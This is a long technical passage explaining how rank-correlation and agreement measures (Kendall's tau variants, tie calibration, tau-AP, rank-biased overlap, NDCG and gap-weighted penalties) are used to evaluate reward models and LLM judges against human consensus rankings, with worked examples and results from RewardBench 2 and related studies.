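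A competitor could have exploited this. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded Metric-X's scores into a few broad bands, its average tau-b rose sharply, because tau-b became undefined for many sentences whose translations the metric had trouble telling apart, and those sentences dropped out of the average. Anyone who averages tau-b over prompts should therefore report how many prompts the average covers.

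None of the usual versions gives direct credit for a correct tie. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets 14 of the 15 pairs right if a matching tie counts as right. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets only nine right because it ranks the four equal translations in order. Tau-b is nearly the same for both metrics (0.78 for the first and 0.77 for the second), while gamma is much higher for the second (1.00) than for the first (0.78).

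### Tie calibration

The remedy that Deutsch and colleagues propose is an accuracy that treats a tie as a third possible answer:

tie-aware accuracy = (C + pairs that tie on both sides) / all pairs

This is always defined, and a metric can't improve it by tying pairs that people order. It is unfair to metrics with decimal scores, however, because they almost never produce an exact tie and so miss nearly every human one. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add a step called tie calibration, which treats small differences in score as ties:

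1. List the gaps between the metric's scores for all pairs. Each gap is a candidate threshold ε.
2. For each candidate, count every pair with a gap of at most ε as tied, and compute the tie-aware accuracy.
3. Keep the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

The five-response example shows how calibration works if the consensus is coarser, with scores of 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1. Model P scores the responses 4.6, 4.8, 3.0, 1.4 and 1.2. Before calibration, it gets eight of the ten pairs right, because it puts B above A and D above E where the consensus has ties. A threshold of 0.2 turns both into ties, so P gets all ten right. Raising the threshold to 1.6, the next larger gap in P's scores, would also tie A with C and C with D. Accuracy would fall back to 80%, so calibration picks 0.2.

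Deutsch and colleagues discuss most of the method's weaknesses. A threshold doesn't produce a ranking, because ties aren't transitive. With ε = 1, a score of 1 ties with 2, and 2 ties with 3, but 1 doesn't tie with 3. The method also assumes that a gap of a given size means the same everywhere on the scale.

The best threshold depends on the data. For one metric on Chinese–English translation, the threshold from the 2021 competition didn't suit the 2022 data, probably because human ties had risen from 23% to 41% of pairs. So Deutsch and colleagues choose ε on the same data they use to compare metrics. They argue that this is fair because every metric is treated the same way, but the resulting accuracy is an optimistic estimate of how a metric would do on new data with a fixed threshold.

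Tie-aware accuracy also has a high floor when human ties are common. On the English–German data, a dummy metric that tied every pair scored 53.4%, and the best real metric scored only 60.5%. Deutsch and colleagues suggest also reporting separate figures for ties and ordered pairs, such as the share of human ties that the metric finds and the share of human-ordered pairs that it orders correctly. The dummy would get 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

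Calibration also needs a suitable measure to maximize. Choosing the threshold that gives the highest gamma could hide reversed pairs by turning them into ties, even if people didn't consider the responses equal.

### Tie rules for LLM judges

Researchers who evaluate LLM judges now use several of these conventions, sometimes under confusing names. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of benchmarks for long-form answers, also sets a threshold on score differences, but chooses the one that makes the model tie as often as people do. The choice doesn't depend on whether the model ties the right pairs, so it can't tune the agreement directly, but the model may then have the right number of ties on the wrong pairs.

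In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues report both tau-b and tie-aware accuracy, which sometimes rank models differently. RubricRM-8B, a specialized rubric writer, had a higher tau-b than the general model Qwen3-8B (0.227 against 0.172) but a lower accuracy (35.3% against 40.0%). Without ties, a tau of 0.227 would mean an accuracy of about 61%, so ties must account for much of the gap between that and the reported 35.3%. A rubric with a few yes-or-no criteria can produce only a few different totals, which makes ties likely. The study also leaves undefined correlations out of its averages, so a rubric that gives all eight responses the same total lowers the accuracy but may have no effect on tau-b.

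Not every measure called "Kendall's tau" runs from −1 to 1. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) adjusts language models so that they give several plausible answers with the right probabilities. Its "gated Kendall's tau" compares the model's ranking of the answers with the human one. It is the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree, counting a tie in both as agreement, so it has the same formula as tie-aware accuracy and ranges from 0 to 1. Two unrelated orders without ties would average 0.5 on this measure and 0 on ordinary tau. One of the paper's results, 0.70 on rephrased questions, would be 0.40 if converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

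Even a careful formula can't tell why a judge declined to decide. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, distinguish three kinds of tie, using pairs in which one answer displays citations and the other is plain:

- If the answers have the same content and differ only in the citations, a tie is correct.
- If the plain answer is only slightly more specific, a tie may be a reasonable expression of uncertainty. Both human annotators preferred the plain answer in just 1 of 100 such pairs.
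- If the answer with citations omits a necessary step in the evidence, a tie means that the judge has missed a real difference. Both annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 of 100 such pairs.

Zhao and colleagues gave three judge models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash) increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations. With plain instructions, the worse answer won up to 50.5% of comparisons because of its citations, and the strictest instructions reduced this to zero. But some of the stricter instructions also made the judges call ties between answers that really differed in quality. Accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong answer stayed at 93.0% or higher, so a test that used only such pairs would have missed these mistaken ties.

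The damage would also be hard to see in gamma, because gamma excludes the new ties. Tau-a would fall if the judge had previously ordered those pairs correctly. On the pairs with identical content, only a measure that credits shared ties can show the improvement. Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost decisions by splitting the task. One model call removed the citations and kept the substance of each answer, and a second call compared the results. This picked the better plain answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases but required an extra call.

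When the consensus has fine-grained scores and few ties, tau-a is the safest of the three common measures, because an undecided pair counts as neither right nor wrong but stays in the total. When the consensus has many meaningful ties, tie-aware accuracy is more suitable. Interpreting either result requires the tie rate.

### What tau keeps and what it discards

Tau depends only on order, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. This lets us compare reward models directly, even if their scores have different zero points or ranges.

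For the same reason, a single extreme score has limited influence on tau. If a model copied the consensus scores exactly but gave A a score of 100 instead of 4.8, its tau would still be 1. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, would fall from 1 to 0.62. An outlier can also make a weak metric look good. When Deutsch and colleagues added one extreme point to the scores of an invented, noisy metric, Pearson's correlation was 0.99 and tau was 0.82.

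Tau is the probability that the model orders a randomly chosen pair correctly, minus the probability that it reverses the pair. With ties, this holds exactly for tau-a.

Because tau ignores scale, it can't show whether the scores themselves are sensible. Model S, with its tightly bunched scores, gets the same perfect tau as a model that puts the five responses in the right order and spreads their scores from 1 to 5.

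Tau also doesn't show where in the list an error occurred, so P, with its error at the top, and R, with its error at the bottom, both get 0.8. Some versions of tau correct for this by giving more weight to errors near the top.

Tau doesn't account for the size of the quality gap either, so Q also gets 0.8 despite its more serious error. Tau does fall further when a response moves many places, because the move reverses many pairs. Swapping A and E would reverse seven pairs and lower tau to −0.4. But that drop reflects the number of places moved, not the difference in quality. Another family of measures weights each pair by its score gap.

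In long lists, this equal weighting gives close pairs a large share of the result. Ten responses form 45 pairs, 24 of which are at most three places apart. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, examined a related problem in judges whose pairwise choices are combined into a Bradley–Terry ranking. In a simulation and on two collections of human-rated texts, pairwise agreement correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the final ranking. Close pairs dominated the agreement figure, but errors on them did little harm to the ranking, and most of the predictive information came from distant pairs. Brocai and Becker recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for close and distant pairs.

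## How is agreement on the best responses measured?

Best-of-n selection depends only on which response is ranked first, but Kendall's tau gives every pair equal weight. In a long list, most pairs lie below the top few places. Suppose a reward model puts the best five of 20 responses in the right order and arranges the other 15 at random below them. Those 15 form 105 of the 190 pairs, so tau averages only 0.45, although the model always picks the best response. Sebastiano Vigna notes in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) that two scoring methods often agree almost completely about the top items yet have a quite low tau.

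Measures of agreement on the best responses either use only the top k places in the rankings or give each place less weight than the one above it.

### Top-1 agreement and top-k overlap

*Top-1 agreement* is the share of prompts on which the reward model and the consensus put the same response first. *Top-k overlap* extends this to the best k responses:

top-k overlap = (number of responses in both top-k sets) / k

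The order within each set doesn't matter. These are the values for four of the models in the five-response example:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P (swaps A and B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model Q (swaps B and C) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Model R (swaps D and E) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Model T (reverses everything) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

Whether P or Q looks better depends on k. At k = 1, Q is right and P is wrong. At k = 2, P is perfect and Q is half right, because Q's top two are A and C. At k = 3, all three models with one swap are perfect.

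The best choice of k is the number of responses that the system will keep. If developers use the reward model for best-of-n selection, k should be 1. If they filter training data and keep the best two responses to each prompt, k should be 2, and P's error is harmless because A and B both go into the dataset.

Even a bad ranking scores high when k is close to the number of responses. T ranks the five responses in the reverse of the consensus order but scores 0.75 at k = 4, because any two sets of four responses out of five share at least three. A random order scores k/n on average, which is 0.8 here.

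### Giving the top more weight without a cutoff

Emine Yilmaz, Javed Aslam and Stephen Robertson proposed tau-AP in 2008 for comparing rankings of search engines. The "AP" stands for average precision, a standard measure of search quality. *Learning to Rank Scientific Documents from the Crowd* (2016) gives the formula:

tau-AP = (2 / (n − 1)) × Σ [C(i) / (i − 1)] − 1, summing over positions i = 2 to n

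To calculate it, we go down the reward model's list, starting from second place. At each position i, C(i) is the number of responses higher in the list that the consensus also ranks above the response at i. There are i − 1 responses above that position, so C(i)/(i − 1) is the share of them that the consensus also ranks higher.

Model P's order is B, A, C, D, E. At position 2, the only response above A is B, which the consensus puts below A, so the share is 0. The other three shares are 1, and tau-AP is (2/4) × 3 − 1 = 0.5. Q's shares are 1, 1/2, 1 and 1, which give 0.75. R's are 1, 1, 1 and 3/4, which give 0.875. Ordinary tau is 0.8 for all three. An error near the top lowers tau-AP more because the share there is calculated from fewer responses.

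Tau-AP also penalizes ranking a bad response too high more than ranking a good one too low. If one model puts E first and another puts A last, and both keep the other responses in order, both have a tau of 0.2 and fail at top-1. But tau-AP is −0.04 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. This suits best-of-n selection, because the first model would return E, a terrible response, and the second would return B, which is nearly as good as A.

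**Weighted tau** gives every pair a weight that depends on the ranks of its two responses:

weighted tau = (weight of correctly ordered pairs − weight of reversed pairs) / weight of all pairs

Grace Shieh introduced a weighted version of Kendall's tau in 1998, and Vigna extended the idea to lists with ties. Hyperbolic weights, a common choice, give the response at rank r a weight of 1/r. The weight of a pair can be the sum of its two responses' weights, as in Vigna's standard version, or their product.

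The choice makes a large difference to P. With hyperbolic weights, its tau is 0.67 if we add them and 0.47 if we multiply them. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, multiply weights of 1/r², which would lower P's value to 0.06. They mainly wanted to identify the best translation system on a limited budget for human evaluation. *Top-Rank-Focused Adaptive Vote Collection for the Evaluation of Domain-Specific Semantic Models* (2020) leaves the importance of first place as a parameter to set for each task. A weighted tau is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state their weights.

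Zouhar and colleagues also mention step functions, which give weight only to the top item or the top three. If the weights in each pair are multiplied and only the top item has a weight above zero, every product is zero and the formula is undefined. If the consensus's top three each have a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, only the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C count, so a model that put E first and kept the others in order would score a perfect 1.

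**Rank-biased overlap**, which William Webber, Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel proposed in 2010, averages the top-k overlap over every depth. If A_d is the overlap at depth d, then

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d − 1) × A_d, summing over d = 1, 2, 3, ...

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top ranks. First place carries about 69% of the total weight when p = 0.5 and about 26% when p = 0.9. For a finite list, the usual method assumes that the overlap at the last depth continues forever. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), a study of cheaper ways to rank search systems, chose p so that the top 10% of the systems had 75% of the weight. It reported rank-biased overlap and tau-AP alongside Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, so readers could see whether a method did better at the top than overall.

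Unlike a correlation, rank-biased overlap runs from 0 to 1, and short lists of the same responses get high values almost automatically. When p = 0.9, model T scores 0.74 even though it reverses every pair, mostly because both lists contain the same five responses, so the formula treats them as agreeing completely from depth 5 onwards. A small p is safer for the short lists common in reward-model tests.

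**Normalized discounted cumulative gain** (NDCG), another measure from search, uses the consensus scores as well as the order. Each response contributes its consensus score, divided by a discount that grows with its position in the reward model's list:

DCG = Σ sᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

Here sᵢ is the consensus score of the response the reward model ranks in position i. NDCG is this total divided by the total for the consensus order, so a perfect order scores 1.

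| Measure | P | Q | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −1 |
| Tau-AP | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | −1 |
| Weighted tau, 1/r added | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 | −1 |
| Weighted tau, 1/r multiplied | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.95 | −1 |
| Weighted tau, 1/r² multiplied | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.99 | −1 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
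| NDCG | 0.993 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.72 |

NDCG is the only measure in the table that ranks P above Q. P's error is nearer the top of the list, but Q's involves a much larger gap in true scores, which the other measures don't account for.

The NDCG values also fall in a narrow range. A random order of these five responses would average 0.86, so a value of 0.9 would be poor. The range depends on where the rating scale starts, because even the worst response contributes at least 1 point on a scale from 1 to 5. If we subtract 1 from every consensus score, T's NDCG falls from 0.72 to 0.61, although neither order changes. Some researchers use 2^s − 1 as the gain instead of the score s, which makes the best responses count for much more. NDCG values from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same scale and gain formula.

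*Weighting by Tying* (2023) reviews several of the many other variants, including one that replaces each rank i with w^i, for some w between 0 and 1, and then calculates Pearson's correlation. With w = 0.5, P would score 0.57, Q 0.89 and R 0.99, a pattern close to that of rank-biased overlap.

### When the two lists contain different responses

A judge that names only its best three of 20 responses produces a list that may share only some of its members with the consensus's top three. Ordinary tau needs both lists to rank the same responses. Ronald Fagin, Ravi Kumar and D. Sivakumar showed in *Comparing Top k Lists* (2003) how to count reversed pairs in this situation. Their method assumes that a response missing from a list ranks below every response in it. It then takes every pair of responses that appear in either list and assigns a penalty:

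- If both lists contain both responses, the penalty is 1 when the lists disagree about their order and 0 otherwise.
- If one list contains both responses and the other contains only one, the second list implicitly ranks the missing response lower. The penalty is 1 if the first list ranks that response higher.
- If each list contains a different one of the two, the lists must disagree, so the penalty is 1.
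- If one list contains both responses and the other contains neither, there is no way to know the second list's order. The penalty is a fixed number, usually between 0 (assume agreement) and 1/2 (assume an even chance of disagreement).

In our example, the consensus top-two list is A, B. Model P's list is B, A, which has a penalty of 1. Model Q's list is A, C. Like the consensus list, it puts A ahead of B and C, but it implicitly puts C above B, so its penalty is also 1. R's penalty is 0. T's list is E, D, which shares no response with the consensus list. Four pairs have a penalty of 1 and two have a penalty of 1/2, so the total is 5, the largest possible for lists of two.

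This method gives P and Q the same score, while top-2 overlap gives P a perfect score because it ignores the order within the top two. Rank-biased overlap can also compare lists with different members, but it uses only their overlap at each depth, not the order of individual pairs.

### Ties for first place

Top-1 agreement needs a rule for when the reward model gives several responses its highest score. The GenRubric study by Chen and colleagues uses a strict rule, counting a hit only if every response with the top score under the generated rubric also has the top score under the expert rubric.

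Model U gives A and B the same top score, but only A is the consensus winner, so U misses. If A and B were tied for first in the consensus, U would get a hit, and so would P, which puts B alone in first place. A model therefore gets a hit when every response it ranks first is a consensus winner, even if it leaves out other joint winners.

This rule produces very low values for rubrics that often give tied scores. In the study's main test, each rubric ranked eight responses, so a random order without ties would get a hit on at least 12.5% of queries. Nine of the 12 general models and existing rubric writers scored below that, although all 12 had a positive tau-b. Qwen3-Max, for example, had a tau-b of 0.26 but got a hit on only 6.9% of queries, while the small model Qwen3-4B-Base had a tau-b of 0.12 and got a hit on 10.4%. The rubrics probably often left several responses tied for first, rather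 than preferring bad responses.

The ranking of models also depends on the measure. GPT-5.2 had a slightly higher tau-b than the 4-billion-parameter GenRubric model (0.352 against 0.340), but its top-1 agreement was much lower (21.8% against 32.1%). The choice of measure can also change which type of query a model seems to handle better. GPT-5.2's tau-b was higher on legal queries than on medical ones (0.38 against 0.26), but its top-1 agreement was lower (12% against 28%).

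Chen and colleagues also measured agreement on only the three responses that the expert rubric rated highest. GPT-5.2's tau-b fell from 0.35 with all eight responses to 0.16 with three, and the 8-billion-parameter GenRubric model's fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Some fall is expected, because the best three responses are usually closer in quality than all eight. Top-1 agreement rose for both models, but picking the best of three is easier than picking the best of eight. The restricted test can't show whether a rubric would rank a poor response above all three, because it leaves out the poor responses.

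### How RewardBench 2 scores a choice among four

In five of the six subject areas of RewardBench 2, each prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones. A reward model gets the point if it scores the correct response highest. Malik and colleagues chose this format partly because guessing gets only 25% right, compared with 50% when choosing between two responses, so good models can score further above chance.

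Choosing the best of four responses is harder than choosing the better of two because the correct response has to beat three alternatives. Suppose a reward model ranks the correct response higher in 80% of correct–incorrect pairs. If the correct response loses to all three alternatives whenever it loses to any, the model's top-1 accuracy is also 80%. If it never loses to more than one, the errors fall on 60% of prompts and top-1 accuracy is only 40%. Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs. RewardBench 2 has new, harder prompts, but the change from two responses to four probably explains part of the drop.

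LLM judges need a rule for ties, and researchers who use this benchmark have adopted different ones:

- Malik and colleagues tried two prompts on each judge. One asked it to pick the best of the four responses, and the other asked for a separate rating from 1 to 10 for each. With ratings, a two-way tie for first that includes the correct response earns 0.5, a three-way tie 0.33 and a four-way tie 0.25. They reported whichever prompt gave the judge the better result, which slightly favours judges over ordinary reward models.
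- *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) averages a judge's ratings over one or more calls and gives the point only if the correct response has the highest average alone. Any tie for first counts as wrong.
- *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares the correct response with each incorrect one twice, in both orders. The result is a win if the correct response beats all three, a loss if any of them beats it and a tie otherwise.
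- *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shows the judge all four responses in random order and asks for the best, so it needs no rule for tied scores.

Partial credit equals the judge's chance of selecting the correct response if the system breaks ties at random, so it is a good estimate of how the judge would perform in best-of-four selection. Counting ties as wrong gives a lower score. Under this strict rule, as under the old machine-translation rule, a judge would score higher if it broke ties at random, but its partial-credit score would stay the same on average. Averaging several calls also breaks many ties, so some of the improvement it brings under the strict rule may come simply from having fewer ties.

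### The Ties subset

The sixth subject area in RewardBench 2, called Ties, has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. Top-1 agreement would be a poor measure here, because it doesn't matter which correct answer comes first. Malik and colleagues instead combine two tests:

1. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one.
2. The margin between the correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

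In the second test, the margin seems to be the difference between the scores of the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. The subset's score is a weighted combination of the two tests, but the paper doesn't state the weights.

We can apply both tests to our example by treating A and B as correct and C, D and E as incorrect. Model P scores A and B at 4.6 and 4.8, and its highest score for an incorrect response is 3.0. The margin is 1.6 and the difference between the correct responses is 0.2, so P passes both tests. Q fails the first test because it scores C above B. U passes both easily, since it gives A and B the same score, although GenRubric's rule counted it as a miss.

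Model S orders every response correctly but fails the second test. It scores A, B and C at 3.04, 3.03 and 3.02, so the gap between the two correct answers is as large as the margin separating them from the incorrect ones. Multiplying all its scores by 100 wouldn't change this, because the test depends on the relative sizes of the gaps, which no measure based only on order can detect. Malik and colleagues argue that these gaps matter in reinforcement learning, where the policy should have a stronger incentive to become correct than to prefer one correct answer over another.

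*Beyond Rubrics* and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* both leave out the Ties subset because it needs a different evaluation method. Leaving it out can change which model scores higher. In Malik and colleagues' results, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B averages 76.1 over all six areas and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averages 75.4. Without Ties, the reward model averages 73.6 and Claude averages 77.0.

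### What a focus on the top leaves out

Top-1 agreement is noisy because it uses very little of the information in a ranking. With five responses, it ignores six of the ten pairs and reduces the other four to a single yes or no, whether the best response beats all the others. On 700 queries, a top-1 agreement of 36% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. When Chen and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model with an added reward for telling responses apart, tau-b rose from 0.353 to 0.357 but top-1 agreement fell from 37.3% to 34.8%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

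The consensus is least certain about which response is best when the top two are nearly equal. If the consensus scores in our example worked like Bradley–Terry scores, a new judge would prefer A to B only 55% of the time. Another panel could easily put B first, and then P would be the only one of P, Q and R with a correct top choice. One remedy is to accept any response whose consensus score is within a set distance of the best. A distance of 0.2 would count P's choice of B as correct. Another remedy is to penalize each miss by how far the chosen response scores below the best one, instead of counting all misses equally.

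When all the candidates are good, the best one may also depend on the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of responses that are both of high general quality, but only one meets a particular user's requirements. Human raters gave even the rejected responses average scores of at least 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. No reward model picked the right response in more than 75.94% of pairs in any of the three subject areas. In the main test, the models didn't see the user's profile, so some of these errors were unavoidable. A reward model that reliably rejects bad answers may still be unable to tell which of two good ones a given user would prefer.

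Errors lower in the list matter when the policy also learns from bad responses. Group relative policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning method, compares each response's score with the average for the same prompt. Training makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 4.8, E 4.6, D 3.0, C 1.4 and B 1.2. Its top-1 agreement is perfect, and best-of-n selection would return the right response. But the average score is 3.0, so training would encourage E, the worst response, almost as strongly as A and would discourage B, the second best. Kendall's tau is −0.2 for this order, which reveals the errors that top-1 agreement misses. This may be one reason Malik and colleagues found that best-of-four accuracy predicted best-of-n results much better than it predicted reinforcement-learning results.

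Some training methods use the lowest-scoring response as an example of what to avoid. For these methods, developers can calculate the same overlap from the bottom of the list. P and Q both put E last, as the consensus does. R's only error is putting D last, so this kind of training would use D instead of E as the example to avoid.

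## How can a misordered pair be charged for the quality gap it gets wrong?

Kendall's tau and top-k agreement don't measure how much better one response is than another. Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses whose true scores are 5 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. One reward model swaps A and B, and another swaps B and C. Each reverses one of the three pairs, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 67% and a tau of 0.33. But the first model's error is worse, because it ranks a weak response above an excellent one, while the second only swaps two weak ones.

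The weighted reversed-pair penalty tells these two models apart.

### The penalty, weighted accuracy and gap-weighted tau

The penalty is a fraction:

W = (sum of the true score gaps of the reversed pairs) / (sum of the true score gaps of all pairs)

The gaps in Yu and colleagues' case are 3 for A–B, 4 for A–C and 1 for B–C, for a total of 8. Swapping A and B gives a W of 3/8, or 0.375. Swapping B and C gives 1/8, or 0.125.

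W is 0 when no pair is reversed and 1 when every pair is. A random order averages 0.5. Two other measures contain the same information:

weighted accuracy = 1 − W

gap-weighted tau = 1 − 2W

If every pair had the same weight, gap-weighted accuracy and gap-weighted tau would equal ordinary pairwise accuracy and ordinary tau. Gap-weighted tau takes its weights from the consensus scores, whereas the weighted taus used to emphasize the top of a list take theirs from the ranks.

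Yu and colleagues describe their penalty in words but give no formula. The documentation for their public software package explains how to run the model and read its output, but not how to calculate the training reward. The definition above is the simplest one that fits their description. Their version is one of several terms in the model's training reward and may scale the sum differently.

In the five-response example, the ten true score gaps add up to 20.8.

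| | P (swaps A and B) | Q (swaps B and C) | R (swaps D and E) | T (reverses everything) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of reversed gaps | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
| W | 0.010 | 0.077 | 0.010 | 1 |
| Weighted accuracy | 0.990 | 0.923 | 0.990 | 0 |
| Gap-weighted tau | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | −1 |
| Ordinary tau | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −1 |

Q's penalty is eight times as large as P's or R's. P and R still get the same value, because W doesn't depend on where in the list an error occurs. It also doesn't depend on the sizes of the model's own scores, so model S, whose scores are bunched together, has a perfect W of 0.

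### How the penalty treats ties

Ties in the consensus cause no difficulty, because a tied pair has a gap of zero and adds nothing to either sum. With the earlier right-or-wrong reference (A and B correct, the rest wrong), the order A, B, C, D, E has a gap-weighted tau of 1, compared with a tau-b of 0.77.

However, coarse consensus scores can hide real preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked annotators to rate two responses separately on a five-point scale and then to say which they preferred. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one response. A penalty weighted by the gap between those ratings would give all these pairs a weight of zero.

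Ties in the model's scores need a rule. If the penalty counts only reversed pairs, a model that gives every response a 3 gets a perfect W of 0. Training a reward model on this penalty alone would encourage it to give responses the same score. The natural remedy is to add half the true score gap for each pair that only the model ties, because breaking the tie at random would add the full gap half the time. The model that gives every response a 3 then has a W of 0.5, the same as random ordering gets on average.

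Under this rule, model U's two ties add little to its W, which is 0.010, because both gaps are only 0.2. The judge that rejected only E and tied the other four had a perfect gamma, but its W would be 0.28 because its ties include pairs such as A–D, which has a gap of 3.4.

### What the penalty means when choosing between two responses

The sum of the reversed gaps has a direct practical meaning. Suppose we draw two of the responses at random and keep the one that the reward model scores higher. If the model orders the pair correctly, we lose nothing. If it reverses the pair, we lose the true score gap. Every pair is equally likely to come up, so the average loss is

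expected best-of-two regret = (sum of reversed gaps) / (number of pairs)

*Regret* is the true quality lost by following the reward model instead of the consensus. For P and R it is 0.2/10, or 0.02 points, and for Q it is 0.16. T always picks the worse response, so its regret is the average gap, 2.08 points. Choosing at random gives an average regret of half that, 1.04.

W is therefore the model's best-of-two regret divided by the largest possible regret. Gap-weighted tau has an even more useful interpretation:

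gap-weighted tau = 1 − (model's regret) / (regret of choosing at random)

Q's value of 0.85 means that using Q avoids 85% of the loss from random choice.

If the responses are independent samples from one policy, the average over their pairs is also an unbiased estimate of the regret on two new responses from that policy to the same prompt. This doesn't hold if the responses come from a mixture of other models, as they do in RABench. The consensus scores must also be right, because any error in them changes the estimated loss.

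The result doesn't extend to choices among more than two responses. The next table gives the average regret when the reward model picks from a random subset of the five responses.

| Responses to choose from | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

P's regret grows with subset size because A and B are more likely to appear together in a larger subset, and P then picks the wrong one. R's error has no effect once the subset has three responses, because at least one of them must be better than both D and E. Q's regret first rises and then falls to zero, because Q picks the wrong response only when B and C are present and A is absent, which can't happen when all five are available.

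With all five responses, P is therefore the only one of the three models with any regret, although its W is an eighth of Q's. Developers who sample many responses and keep one should calculate regret for that number of samples. W is a better guide when the reward model judges pairs, for instance to label one response as chosen and the other as rejected.

Dividing by the total gap also hides how much quality the ranking errors lose. Suppose five responses have consensus scores of 4.04, 4.03, 4.02, 4.01 and 4.00, and a model reverses the whole order. Its W is 1, the worst possible, but its best-of-two regret is only 0.02 points, the same as P's, because the scores are so close together. So the unscaled regret is worth reporting alongside W.

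### Weighted accuracy on real data

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give an explicit formula for weighted accuracy. If gᵢ is the true score of item i and sᵢ is its predicted score, then

weighted accuracy = Σ |gᵢ − gⱼ| × [gᵢ > gⱼ and sᵢ > sⱼ] / Σ |gᵢ − gⱼ| × [gᵢ > gⱼ]

The square brackets equal 1 when the condition inside them is true and 0 otherwise. The formula equals 1 − W, except that a tie in the predicted scores counts as a complete miss. Model U would get 0.981.

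Shejole and colleagues wanted to recover the true scores of items from crowdworkers' pairwise choices, not to test reward models. Some crowdworkers answer carelessly or dishonestly, so their method, BoRaEM, estimates each worker's reliability along with the items' scores. They tested it and seven other methods on two datasets. In FaceAge, workers had judged which of two faces looked older, and the true score was the person's age in years. In the smaller Passage dataset, workers had compared the difficulty of passages whose reading levels were known.

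These are some of the results for Passage:

| Method | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankCentrality (a random-walk method) | 65.22% | 71.30% | 0.289 |
| Simple Bradley–Terry | 68.04% | 74.33% | 0.341 |
| FactorBT (allows for biases such as screen position) | 69.47% | 75.58% | 0.368 |
| BoRaEM | 69.59% | 75.56% | 0.370 |
| CrowdBT (estimates worker reliability) | 70.02% | 75.96% | 0.378 |

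Weighting barely changed the order of the methods. FactorBT trailed BoRaEM on the other two measures and passed it by 0.02 percentage points on the weighted measure, but a difference that small means very little. On FaceAge, BoRaEM was best on all three measures. All these methods learned from the same choices, so they probably made similar mistakes. Gap weights matter more when models with similar accuracy make different kinds of errors, as P and Q do.

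The weighted values were also higher than the ordinary ones for every method, by about 6 percentage points on Passage and 8 on FaceAge, because the methods made fewer mistakes on pairs with wide gaps, as we would expect. Shejole and colleagues list as a drawback that weighted accuracy depends on the distribution of the scores. A model tested on responses of very mixed quality could get a higher value than an equally good model tested on responses that are all similar. Comparing two models is therefore safe only if both scored the same responses.

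### Earlier versions from search research

Researchers who study search engines had a similar problem with ordinary tau. It counts every swapped pair equally, but swapping two nearly identical web pages matters less than swapping a useful page with a useless one. *Generalized Distances between Rankings* (Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2010) extends both Kendall's tau and Spearman's footrule, which adds up the number of places each item has moved. The extended versions account for position weights, item weights and the similarity between items.

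Weighting items by relevance differs from weighting pairs by gap. If we multiply the consensus scores of the two responses in each reversed pair, P's error has a weight of 4.8 × 4.6, or about 22.1, compared with 13.8 for Q's and 1.7 for R's. P then looks worse than Q because its error involves the two most relevant items. The similarity part of Kumar and Vassilvitskii's approach is closer to W. If we measure how different two items are by their true score gap and leave the other weights equal, the distance becomes the sum of the reversed gaps.

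Their definition assumes that an arbitrary rule has already broken any ties. Vigna argues in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* that this is unacceptable when large sets of items have the same score. The objection applies fairly strongly to LLM judges, which often give tied scores.

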